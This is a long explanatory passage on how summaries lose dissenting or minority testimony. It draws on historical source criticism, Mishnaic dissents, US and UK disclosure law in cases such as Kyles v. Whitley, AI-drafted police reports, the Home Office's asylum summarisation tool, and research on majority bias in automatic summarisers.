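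When applied to witnesses, the rule gives historians a reason to look again at an awkward detail that a retelling would tend to remove, but the detail may still be false. Langlois and Seignobos point out that vivid, precise details are easy to transfer from one person or country to another.

### One gospel or four

Around the year 170, Tatian combined the four gospel accounts of Jesus's life into a continuous narrative, the *Diatessaron*, or "through the four". *Narrative Consolidation* (Finger, Cortes and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an ancient forerunner of merging the gospels by computer. Syriac-speaking churches used it for generations. Matthew names Joseph's father as Jacob and Luke names him as Heli, so anyone combining their accounts has to choose one, give both or leave the matter out. Theodoret, a fifth-century bishop in Syria, complained that Tatian had cut the genealogies. He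 wrote that he had collected more than two hundred copies of the *Diatessaron* and replaced them with the four gospels.

Most churches kept the four gospels separate, each under its own name, with their contradictions intact. The reader has to do more work, but can see which writer said what. Bloch traces the birth of biblical criticism to the comparison of the gospel narratives, which nobody could have made from the *Diatessaron* alone because it merges the four into one narrative. But the churches left out other gospels, such as those attributed to Thomas and Peter.

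### Why the rabbis recorded the losing side

The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law that rabbis compiled around the year 200, often records an overruled opinion beside the ruling, with the name of the rabbi who held it. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Eduyot.1.5* gives as one reason that a later court may rely on the lone opinion if it prefers it. The passage adds that a court can set aside another court's decision only if it is greater in both wisdom and number.

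Rabbi Judah offers almost the opposite reason in *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 1 Mishnah 6*. If someone arrives with a tradition that contradicts the accepted practice, others can tell him that what he heard was the refuted opinion of a particular man. Rabbi Judah keeps the dissent so that people can recognise it as rejected, while the other rabbi keeps it so that a court can revive it. Both reasons require the dissenter's name, because a note that "some disagreed" would give a later court nobody to rely on and would not help anyone trace a stray tradition to its source. Posen Library's *Mishnah Eduyyot* also gives a moral reason. It records the overruled opinions of the great teachers Hillel and Shammai to teach later generations not to insist on their own.

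Akavia ben Mahalalel, a rabbi who had held out against his colleagues on four points, told his son from his deathbed to give up those positions. The son asked why he had not done so himself. In *Mishnayos Eduyos Perek 5 Mishnah 7* Akavia answers that he and his opponents had each heard their versions from many people, so each side held to what it had received. His son, however, had heard Akavia's version from only one man and the opposing version from many. Akavia still thought he was right, but his son had less evidence for that view than he did.

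### A wrong memory as evidence

A false statement can be good evidence about the person who made it. Bloch thinks that merely proving a charter attributed to Charlemagne is a forgery is of little use. But if the historian can show that people around the emperor Frederick Barbarossa forged it to support his imperial ambitions, it becomes a source on the twelfth century.

On 17 March 1949 police shot dead Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker, as he and his workmates left their factory in Terni, central Italy, to protest against NATO. Many people who later told the oral historian Alessandro Portelli about the death placed it in 1952 or 1953, when the steelworks dismissed workers in large numbers. Portelli (1989), in *Historia y memoria*, argues that the mistake was too consistent and too common to result from poor individual memories. According to History Matters, a university guide for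 history teachers, the narrators changed the facts to make the death less senseless. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what the death had come to mean to the town, even though they are unreliable about the date. A summary that changed 1953 to 1949 without saying so would give the right date but leave out what Portelli found.

The written sources were not much better. Two national newspapers, *Il Messaggero* and *Corriere della Sera*, printed nearly identical reports, from which Portelli infers that both were paraphrasing one text, surely a police statement. *Il Messaggero* also got the victim's name wrong, calling him Alvaro instead of Luigi. The court file consisted mostly of spoken testimony that police officers and clerks had written down. In court, the workers' leaders denied that there had been any demonstration and said that the men were simply leaving work, and many narrators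 repeated this to Portelli. Some even moved the shooting to the end of a shift to fit this account. Yet one former organiser told him that they had organised a demonstration.

Langlois and Seignobos believed that errors are personal and tend to diverge, while correct observations agree. Terni is a counterexample, and Bloch encountered another in the trenches in 1917. His regiment captured a German reservist, a merchant from Bremen, or *Brême* in French. Soon soldiers behind the lines were saying that the prisoner had kept a shop in Braisne, a few kilometres away, and was a spy. They had mistaken an unfamiliar name for a familiar one, and the mistake spread because they already believed in German cunning.

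### What historians leave out

Historians throw away a good deal of evidence. Editors discard every manuscript copied from another that still survives, since it can add only new errors. Langlois and Seignobos reject anything from an author who could not have known the facts, and they reject legend altogether. They compare removing the miracles from a legend and keeping the rest to cutting Puss in Boots from the fairy tale and keeping the Marquis of Carabas as a historical figure. Rejecting legend is harder to defend than the other rules, because it can erase the history of people who passed it on by word of mouth. The two men also did not apply their doubt to their own claims. They assert in their book, without citing any evidence, that no black people had ever developed a civilisation.

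They did insist that historians show what they had done. An editor should print the rejected readings in the notes, so that a competent reader who disagrees can rebuild the text. The author of a specialised study should give a reference for every fact, estimate the value of each document, and list the points that remain doubtful. Lord Mersey's chapter on the *Titanic* would not have met this standard, because it gave a reference for Lightoller's answer but none for the witnesses who contradicted him.

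Historians don't always follow these rules. Langlois and Seignobos complain that their colleagues state as fact whatever a single ancient writer reports, so that the wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus describes, seem more certain than the French Revolution, which hundreds of contemporaries described in contradictory ways. They add that a historian with too many documents to read relies on other people's work and keeps quiet about it to avoid scandal. *The Force of the Anomaly*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Bloch's book on the fall of France cites Hermann Rauschning's fake conversations with Hitler three times without questioning them. Because Bloch named his source, later readers could find the error.

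## What does the law require when witnesses disagree?

When two doubtful statements conflict, a criminal court has to convict or acquit, whereas a historian can leave the question open. The law therefore puts the burden of proof on the prosecution, and jurors who can't decide whom to believe should acquit. Other rules cover how jurors should treat conflicting testimony and which testimony prosecutors must disclose to the defence.

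### Weighing testimony without counting heads

Courts in continental Europe once counted witnesses. Under the medieval rules of proof, a judge could generally convict someone of a serious crime only on a confession or the testimony of two eyewitnesses. The French revolutionaries abolished this system. Under the French code of 1808, jurors heard that the law did not require them to accept a fact as true because a given number of witnesses attested to it. French jurors still hear a later version of this instruction, which asks whether they have an *intime conviction*, or inner certainty. German judges also weigh evidence freely, but they must give written reasons.

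American judges give similar advice. California's standard criminal instruction on conflicting evidence tells jurors, "Do not simply count the number of witnesses who agree or disagree", and not to disregard any witness without a reason. Other California instructions say that one witness can prove a fact, and that two people may see the same event differently. Jurors should consider how well the witness could see, whether they have a motive to lie, and whether they said something different earlier. Georgia's traditional instruction tells jurors to settle a conflict without concluding that anyone lied, if they can, and to choose whom to believe only if they can't.

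In England, the judge summarises the evidence for jurors before they decide. Since *R v Turnbull* (1976), a judge in a case that depends on disputed identification has had to warn them that a convincing witness can be mistaken, and "that a number of such witnesses can all be mistaken". The Court of Appeal also said in that case that if prosecutors know a witness's first description to the police differed materially from the defendant's appearance, they should give the defence the details.

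### The duty to disclose

In the United States, prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defendant rests on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The Supreme Court held that suppressing such evidence violates due process if it is material to guilt or punishment, even if the prosecutors act in good faith. Later cases extended the rule to evidence that only damages the credibility of a prosecution witness. A witness's earlier, contradictory statement can therefore qualify even if it doesn't suggest that someone else committed the crime.

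Evidence is "material" if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), Justice Souter explained that a defendant need not show that the jury would more likely than not have acquitted, only that the suppression undermines confidence in the verdict. England's Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 sets a broader test, requiring prosecutors to disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case or assisting the defence.

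### The descriptions that did not fit Curtis Kyles

On 20 September 1984 a man shot Dolores Dye, aged 60, in the car park of a Schwegmann's supermarket in New Orleans and drove off in her red Ford LTD. Police took statements from six eyewitnesses. All six said the gunman was black, and four said he had braided hair. They disagreed about nearly everything else. Two put his age at 17 or 18, and another said he looked as old as 28. One described him as 5 feet 4 or 5 inches tall with a medium build, and another as slim and close to six feet tall. One said his hair was shoulder-length and another said it was short, and only one mentioned a moustache.

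Two days later an informant known as Beanie told police that he had bought the car from Curtis Kyles. Kyles was thin and about six feet tall. Beanie was 22, 5 feet 5 inches and 159 pounds, and several defence witnesses later said that he wore his hair in braids around the time of the murder. The detectives showed five of the eyewitnesses a photo line-up that included Kyles but not Beanie. Three picked out Kyles, and two could not confidently identify him.

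A summary that kept only the details most witnesses gave would have read "a black man with braided hair". That fits both Kyles and Beanie, because Kyles sometimes wore plaits too. Height and build could have distinguished them, but the witnesses disagreed about both. Some of the conflicting testimony counted against Kyles, since the tall, slim description fits him better than Beanie.

Kyles's lawyer asked for any evidence favourable to the defence. The prosecutors replied that they had none, although the State held all six eyewitness statements, records of Beanie's inconsistent accounts, a police memorandum about searching Kyles's rubbish, and evidence linking Beanie to other crimes, including another murder. The prosecutors also did not disclose a list of the cars parked at the shop that night, which did not include Kyles's. The first jury deadlocked. A second jury heard four eyewitnesses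 identify Kyles, convicted him and sentenced him to death.

The prosecutor had called Henry Williams and Isaac Smallwood his two best witnesses. Their earlier statements differed from what they told the second jury:

| Witness | Told police soon after the shooting | Told the second jury |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | The killer was 19 or 20, 5'4" or 5'5", 140 to 150 pounds, of medium build, with what looked like plaited hair | He saw Kyles struggle with Dye and shoot her |
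| Smallwood | He heard a pop, saw a woman on the ground, and saw the gunman only inside the car, which he called a Thunderbird | He saw Kyles struggle with Dye and shoot her with a small black .32, then leave in her LTD |

The defence could have used these statements to argue that Williams had described Beanie and that someone had coached Smallwood. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial by a vote of five to four.

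### Why the Court added the evidence up

The lower court had repeatedly called individual withheld items insignificant or not decisive. Souter held that a court has to assess what each item contributes, but must then judge whether their combined effect is material. Bayes' rule shows why the combined effect matters. Suppose the trial evidence makes the odds of guilt 99 to 1, and four withheld items, each independent of the others, would each divide those odds by three. Any one of them alone leaves the odds at 33 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent, and seems trivial. All four together reduce the odds to about 1.2 to 1, or 55 per cent.

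In Kyles's case the items also affected one another. Souter wrote that the verdict might have survived doubts about two eyewitnesses if the police had found the murder weapon and the victim's purse in circumstances above suspicion. But they found the gun behind Kyles's stove and the purse in his rubbish after tips from Beanie, who had visited the flat the day before the search. A jury that distrusted Beanie might have wondered whether he had planted both.

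The Court also made the prosecutor responsible for estimating the combined effect of the withheld evidence, because only the State knows what it has withheld. This responsibility covers favourable evidence that the police have not passed on. Souter did not require prosecutors to open their whole file, but he expected a careful prosecutor to disclose evidence when in doubt. He noted that the American Bar Association's standards already called for more disclosure than the Constitution does.

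### Scalia's answer

In his dissent, Justice Scalia argues that Souter examined the withheld evidence at length but hurried through the rest. No witness had ever identified anyone but Kyles. Two of the four at trial, Robert Territo and Darlene Kersh, had given no earlier statement that contradicted their testimony. All four reaffirmed their choice after seeing Kyles and Beanie side by side, and the courts that compared the two men found no facial resemblance. Scalia wrote that people recognise each other by face, so a wrong estimate of height does little to weaken an identification.

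He also objected that the defence needed several unlikely things to be true at once. Four people had to mistake the real killer for the same innocent man, who also had to be the man Beanie had chosen to frame. Police had no lead until Beanie named Kyles, so his accusation is probably why the witnesses were shown Kyles's photograph. That would explain part of the coincidence, but not why three of them chose that photograph from six. If all five who saw the line-up had picked at random, the chance of at least three choosing Kyles would have been about 3.5 per cent.

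Scalia disagreed most sharply about whether doubt about one witness should spread to the others. He thought a juror who lost faith in Williams had no reason to lose faith in Territo. That is right if the witnesses are independent. But if someone coached Smallwood, a juror may reasonably wonder whether the same people coached the rest. Kersh, who had given no statement at the time, later swore in an affidavit that she had never seen the killer's face, and that people she took for police and prosecutors had told her whom to identify. The Court was not ruling on the affidavit, and the State could have disputed it.

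The dissent also quotes an example of when one contrary witness matters. If there are only two eyewitnesses and one says that the defendant is definitely not the man, a court would overturn a conviction based on the other. But if forty-nine of fifty eyewitnesses identify him, and the fiftieth, without his glasses on a misty evening, says only that the criminal looked something like him, "the result might well be different". Whether the constitutional duty protects a minority account therefore depends on the quality of that account and the strength of everything against it, and the prosecutor makes that judgement first.

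The disclosure rule depends on whether a jury could reasonably have used the statement, and a lawyer can judge that without knowing who killed Dolores Dye. The Court did not find that Kyles was innocent or that Williams's first description was right. Three more juries failed to reach a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1998.

### One witness who contradicted himself

In *Smith v. Cain*, the contradiction was mainly between one witness's own statements. In March 1995 armed men burst into a house in New Orleans and killed five people. Larry Boatner, who survived, identified Juan Smith at trial as the first man through the door. His testimony was the only evidence linking Smith to the crime. But Detective John Ronquillo's undisclosed notes recorded that Boatner had said at the scene that he could describe the attackers only as black males. Five days later Boatner told him by telephone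 that he "couldn't see faces" and would not know the men if he saw them. In 2012 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial by eight votes to one. The State gave reasons why the jury might have disbelieved these earlier statements, but the majority was not confident that the jury would have.

In *Smith v. Cain* (2012), Justice Thomas, the lone dissenter, pointed to other statements that supported Boatner's testimony. Within hours of the shooting, Boatner had described the man who put a pistol in his face as brown-skinned, with a low haircut and gold in his mouth. Over four months he looked at 84 photographs and identified only Smith's. Thomas concluded that, given this evidence, a different verdict was possible but not reasonably probable.

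Ronquillo's notes also show how a short summary can lose a detail. In his handwritten note of the telephone call, he recorded that Boatner could not identify anyone, but also that Boatner "glanced at 1st one—saw man—through door". In his typed version, he recorded only that Boatner could not identify any perpetrators. The omitted glance best fitted Boatner's trial testimony, and Thomas relied on it. Because the original note survived, both sides could argue over what it meant.

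### How courts record their own disagreements

Judges are stricter about recording each other's views than witnesses' accounts. American appellate courts publish dissents with the majority opinion, under the dissenters' names. When Kyles lost in the lower court, Judge King dissented, doubting whether "the State has sentenced to death the right man". Justice Stevens later wrote that his own review had left him with the same degree of doubt. Her dissent served the purpose one rabbi in the Mishnah gave for recording minority opinions, because a higher court could take it up. Other courts keep disagreement private, including the Court of Justice of the European Union, which publishes one judgment and no dissents.

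Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, if a public inquiry panel cannot agree on its report, the report must reasonably reflect the points of disagreement. The rule covers disagreement among panel members, so it would not have required Lord Mersey to mention the witnesses who saw the *Titanic* break.

### When software writes the first draft

A police report is often the only official record of an incident, and it influences detention decisions and plea bargains, according to the law-review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025). Many cases end in a plea, so no jury hears the witnesses.

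Some American police forces now use language models to write first drafts of reports. In some systems the officer types in facts or answers spoken questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that others work from body-camera recordings. Software transcribes the audio, a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, and the officer reviews it. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group, warned that errors in transcribing garbled speech can compound the language model's own errors. One such product, sold by Axon, leaves blanks for the officer to fill in.

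In a well-known failure in Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) traces the mistake to a Disney film playing in the background. Nobody is likely to believe that error, but an officer would find it harder to notice that a draft had left out one bystander's remark, because the text would still read well.

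California's law on these drafts, Senate Bill 524, passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when AI writes a report narrative from body-worn or vehicle camera recordings or from an officer's dictation, according to *SB 524* by the law firm Aleshire & Wynder. Agencies must have a policy requiring such reports to disclose the use of AI and carry an officer's verification. They must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, according to the bill's official digest, which CalMatters reproduces.

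Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. But if the model left out a witness's remark, the remark will appear in neither version, and only the recording will show that the witness made it. According to a press release from the California Senate, the law is also meant to identify the footage behind each report, which a lawyer would need to find the omission.

In Arizona, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office has issued guidance on disclosing AI use in police narratives, but it doesn't have the force of California's statute. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, November 2026) reported on the office's email to police agencies about disclosure. The office proposed wording after a court commissioner complained of too little information about AI's role in two cases, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office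 Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

### What a wrong report does to memory

An erroneous report may also change what its readers remember. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The misinformation significantly impaired memory and influenced perceptions, especially among people who identified strongly with the police.

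The team tested two safeguards, asking readers to look actively for errors and showing them body-camera footage. In the paper, the team described these as largely effective, but in a conference presentation of the work, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing and colleagues, 2026), it described the protection as partial.

The experiment tested one erroneous report of one incident, which participants had read about rather than witnessed, and the researchers did not ask a model to combine conflicting statements. Even so, the result supports taking statements before witnesses or officers read a report, for the same reason that police try to keep witnesses from discussing a crime.

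### Summaries of asylum interviews

The most detailed official figures on AI case summaries come from the British Home Office, which decides asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes, or 32 per cent, faster than a comparison group.

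Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information. After the first pilot, 26 users answered a survey. Of these, 77 per cent said the tool helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. About 23 per cent, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. This made it slower to check a statement in a summary against the claimant's words.

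The Home Office found no sign that the tool changed the quality of decisions. But specialists had already removed the bad summaries they found, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when caseworkers receive every summary.

The Home Office gave the tool to all its asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Between April and July its specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22 per cent failed, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. At a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. The Home Office has not explained how it chose the 203 summaries. If it chose them at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent.

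The pilot's 9 per cent and the later 22 per cent measure different things. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a blog post based partly on freedom-of-information replies, gives the marking rule. A summary fails if the reviewer finds it not useful for getting to know the case or scores it 2 or below for consistency. Reviewers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The later figure may therefore miss many omissions, the kind of error most likely to remove a divergent detail. Illingworth also counts 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 unexplained.

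The Open Rights Group, which collected much of this evidence, wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. In its October 2026 report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the group says that specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. This figure relies on an estimate of about 70,000 cases over four months, because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. The group identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the failure rates may not apply to newer models.

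Ministers answer that a person always makes the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, says that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A caseworker who does so can catch what the summary left out. But Illingworth notes that the 23 minutes saved came from time spent reviewing the transcript, so it is unclear how closely caseworkers would still read it if the saving held up in practice.

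Claimants are poorly placed to catch omissions. They can correct their interview record but cannot see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that AI has summarised the interview. A March 2026 legal opinion, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools may breach its duties on procedural fairness and data protection. Outsiders also have limited means of checking. In June 2026 the information regulator, the ICO, allowed the Home Office to withhold material about the pilot tests (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

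Each of these summaries covers one interview with one person, so the failure rates measure how often the tool misreports a single account, not how it treats a witness whom others contradict. Johari (2026), writing on refugee law, argues that a generative model reconstructs testimony, whereas a search tool only finds it. Reconstruction can matter a great deal in an asylum case because officials may treat a discrepancy in a claimant's story as a sign of lying. A model that removes a real discrepancy hides evidence from the caseworker, while one that adds a false discrepancy could lead officials to refuse a truthful claim.

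Lawyers also use AI to summarise depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before an American trial. Traditional deposition summaries cite the transcript page and line for each point. The same citations in an AI summary would let readers find the witness's own words, but the Home Office's pilot summaries lacked such references.

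## Why do automatic summaries favour the typical account?

The Home Office's checks show how often its summaries fail, but not why. Researchers have mostly studied the causes using product reviews, film reviews and reports of medical trials, which are available in large public collections, often with human-written summaries. These collections rarely record which account was true, so studies of them show how summarisers treat uncommon opinions and findings, but give only indirect evidence of how they treat true testimony.

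### Ranking sentences by resemblance

Early summarisers were mostly extractive and had to decide which sentences to copy. Erkan and Radev (2011), in *LexRank*, proposed choosing the sentences that most resemble the others. They represent each sentence as a list of its word counts, multiplying each count by a weight that is larger for words that few documents contain. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine between their lists, the same measure that search programs apply to embeddings. The score *p* of a sentence *u* is then

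*p*(*u*) = *d*/*N* + (1 − *d*) Σ [sim(*u*, *v*) / total(*v*)] *p*(*v*)

The sum runs over every sentence *v*. Here total(*v*) is the sum of *v*'s similarities to all the sentences, including itself, *N* is the number of sentences, and *d* is a small constant, typically between 0.1 and 0.2. In effect, the formula divides each sentence's score among the sentences it resembles. Erkan and Radev adapted it from PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, and describe the links between sentences as votes.

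The paper's worked example uses news reports about Iraq's refusal to cooperate with United Nations weapons inspectors in 1998. Five of its sentences are enough to show the effect. The last column gives the formula's solution for these five alone, with *d* = 0.15.

| Sentence | What it reports | Summed similarity to the other four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Iraq's vice president announces that Iraq will not reverse its decision to stop cooperating with inspectors | 0.92 | 0.21 |
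| B | The vice president announces that Iraq rejects cooperation with the UN except on lifting the blockade | 1.09 | 0.23 |
| C | Baghdad had decided in October to stop cooperating with the inspectors | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| D | A UN envoy announces that Iraq will not reverse its decision | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| E | The vice president tells reporters that Iraq cannot deal with the Security Council's representatives without a clear stance on the blockade | 0.25 | 0.17 |

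E comes last, with a similarity to A of only 0.02, although the same man is speaking in both. Any detail that only one source gives lowers a sentence's score in the same way. Words that no other sentence uses add nothing to the overlap, but they lengthen the sentence's list, and the cosine divides by that length. Rare words also carry the largest weights, so an unusual detail lowers the score more.

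Erkan and Radev designed their method to exclude anything unrelated to the main theme from a general summary. When they tested it by adding two irrelevant documents to each set of ten, its performance barely dropped. The method scores a sentence by its similarity to other sentences. They gave more weight to similarity with high-scoring sentences, so that the sentences of one stray document could not raise each other's scores. This is sensible for a news digest, but the method would treat a lone witness's long, consistent statement the same way as a stray document.

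A flat contradiction fares better because it uses nearly the same words as the claim it denies, so the sentences it contradicts raise its LexRank score. But to avoid repetition, the program in which Erkan and Radev ran LexRank lowers the score of any sentence that resembles one already chosen. It could therefore drop either the claim or its denial as a duplicate, silently resolving the conflict.

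Language models do not run this calculation, and whether repetition inside the prompt affects them in a similar way is a separate question.

### Popularity as the goal

Many of the people who built review summarisers wanted the typical opinion. In *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization as Copycat-Review Generation*, Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov (2019) say they aim for the "dominant" opinions, which they consider useful for quick decisions. Their program learns to write a new review of a product from the existing ones, and a variable controls how far the new review departs from the rest. To produce a summary, they set that variable to its average, which minimises novelty. *OpinionDigest* (2020) describes a more direct method, which groups similar opinions into clusters and builds the summary from the largest ones.

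*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) defines a faithful summary in a way that favours the typical account. If eight hotel guests complain about dusty carpets and five about small rooms, and there is space for only one complaint, the faithful summary reports the carpets. The paper defines "factual" separately: if five guests found the rooms small and three found them large, "The rooms were large" is factual, because some guests said so. Mentioning a burst pipe that flooded one guest's room would therefore be factual too, but a summary that chose by number of complaints would report the carpets instead. The definition of faithfulness also mentions importance, but the carpet example goes by the number of complaints.

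Evaluation also favours the typical account. Bražinskas and colleagues paid online workers to write reference summaries, each covering eight reviews, and judged programs partly by ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. They also asked people to rate how well each summary reflected the consensus. If the reference for a heater omits three reviewers' reports of a scorched wall, a sentence about the scorching doesn't raise the score and uses up space. ROUGE can also penalise attribution. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that it gives a lower score to "The reviewers found the rooms to be clean" when the reference has "The rooms were clean".

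*Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (Malon, 2023) proposes a score based on how many reviews agree with each statement in a summary. On Amazon reviews, human summaries scored only slightly better than randomly chosen extracts, while a program that picked widely supported sentences one at a time scored twice as high as the humans. Malon suspects that people cannot remember a large set of reviews well enough to weigh them. But the people writing the summaries may also have included uncommon points because they thought buyers would want them, and a system that maximises this score would remove those points.

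Summaries can have goals other than reflecting the most popular opinions. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), raters list the distinct positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and prefer the summary that covers similar proportions of both. Each opinion counts once, however many people hold it. When an editor needs one summary of several academic peer reviews, the difficulty is judging how reliable each referee's evidence is. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports that most systems for this task treat all the referees' evidence as equally reliable. A detailed objection from the only referee who checked the proof then counts for no more than a line of praise.

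### Too few words for everyone

Summaries are usually much shorter than their sources. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) uses film data in which an average film has 27 critics' reviews totalling 822 tokens and a summary of 32 tokens, about the length of one review. Its medical summaries average 101 tokens for about 2,600 tokens of trial reports. Whoever writes the summary has to leave out most of what the sources contain. The length limit does not determine which points are left out, but a writer whose goal is to report the popular opinion will use the few available words for that.

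Long inputs cause a further loss. Bhaskar and colleagues summarised hotels with about 100 reviews each, or about 16,000 words in total. GPT-3.5 could not process that much at once, so they had it summarise in rounds. It did well on inputs under 1,000 words, but repeated rounds made its selection of viewpoints more general and less faithful. The errors could also inflate a minority view. In one summary, a single guest's remark that you had to drive everywhere became the view of "a few reviewers", who supposedly also thought that the hotel was not central. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so they need fewer rounds, but people still ask for short summaries.

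An account's position in the prompt can also affect how well the summary represents it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries resemble the beginning of the source text slightly more than the middle or end, though only 5.4 to 7.6 per cent of the Amazon examples favoured the beginning by a clear margin. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. A lone account may therefore be better represented if it comes first than if it comes in the middle.

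### Do summaries follow the balance of the sources?

DeYoung and colleagues tested whether a summary changes when the balance of its sources changes. They used about 9,000 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes, whose staff condense critics' verdicts into a short consensus and publish the percentage of positive reviews. A separate program estimated how positive each summary was, and the researchers used *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how closely this estimate matched the percentage. They then took films with mixed reviews, deleted between 10 and 100 per cent of either the positive or the negative reviews, and summarised the rest.

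| Summaries by | *R*², all reviews | *R*², after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes staff | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| QT (extractive) | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| AceSum | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Apart from GPT-4, every system matched the critics less well than the staff did. After the deletions, most of the systems changed their tone too little. Summaries tended to be either clearly positive or clearly negative, and only a large change in the reviews moved them from one to the other. A summary could therefore stay favourable while a substantial minority of critics turned against the film.

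GPT-4's drop from 0.81 to 0.46 is the largest in the table. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen the films' published verdicts in training, which would help with the real set of reviews but not with an altered one. They did not test this, and the two columns are not strictly comparable because the second covers only films with mixed reviews. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have done well on the full set because its summaries were about four times as long as the staff's.

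Their medical test used about 2,600 Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical trials. A program judged whether each summary reported a significant effect, and the researchers compared that with the combined statistical result of the trials. The human summaries matched the statistics 68.6 per cent of the time and GPT-4's 64 per cent. Only about a third of the human summaries report an effect, so a program that always answered "no effect" would probably score about as well. When the researchers removed trials from 139 reviews with conflicting evidence to reverse the correct conclusion, GPT-4's agreement fell to 53 per cent.

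Shuffling the documents, which should change nothing, also shifted the tone of the film summaries and sometimes reversed the conclusions of the medical ones. GPT-4's summaries changed less than those of most systems in this test.

These scores measure whether a summary gets the average right. DeYoung and colleagues write that a summary of mixed reviews should also convey that the critics disagreed, but their measure does not check for this. If half the critics loved a film and half hated it, "a passable film" would score well even though no critic held that view.

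In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) later looked more directly at the smaller side, giving five models sets of eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets to summarise. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest divided 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. With a simple request for a summary, one measure rated 55 to 58 per cent of the review summaries and 66 to 67 per cent of the tweet summaries unfair, meaning that the two sides did not appear in proportion. The measure counts departures in either direction, so it does not show that the majority gained. Three of the five models scored exactly two thirds on the tweets. A system that wrote the same mix of opinions every time would get that score, because its mix could match only one of the three kinds of set. The tweet result therefore fits DeYoung's finding that summaries respond too little to their sources at least as well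 as it fits a bias towards the majority.

Summaries were fairest when the prompt stated how many reviews were on each side. Asking the model to count the opinions first helped the larger models when the prompt also included instructions such as working step by step, but it reduced the share of unfair review summaries by less than four percentage points. Some of the imbalance evidently comes from how a model selects material by default, since better information about the proportions improves the result. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) similarly found that models summarising product reviews and social-media posts overweighted majority views less when they received a small sample whose mix matched the whole collection.

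In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) also used Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and had a language model look for conflict in them. For about 40 per cent of films, critics gave directly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the script or the acting. When the summarising model had to reconcile the reviews itself, some strong models, including GPT-5, represented the disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Merging the opinions before any model wrote the summary made the results steadier. Older results such as DeYoung's may therefore exaggerate the problem for the best current models, though many organisations use smaller, cheaper ones.

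### When the qualification disappears

A summary can also lose its source's limits when there is only one source and nobody disagrees. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the originals. Of these, 4,300 condensed abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 condensed full medical articles. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conclusion becomes broader:

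- a claim about the people in a study turns into a claim about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one
- a description becomes a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a treatment.

A trial in one of these abstracts found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without changing their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

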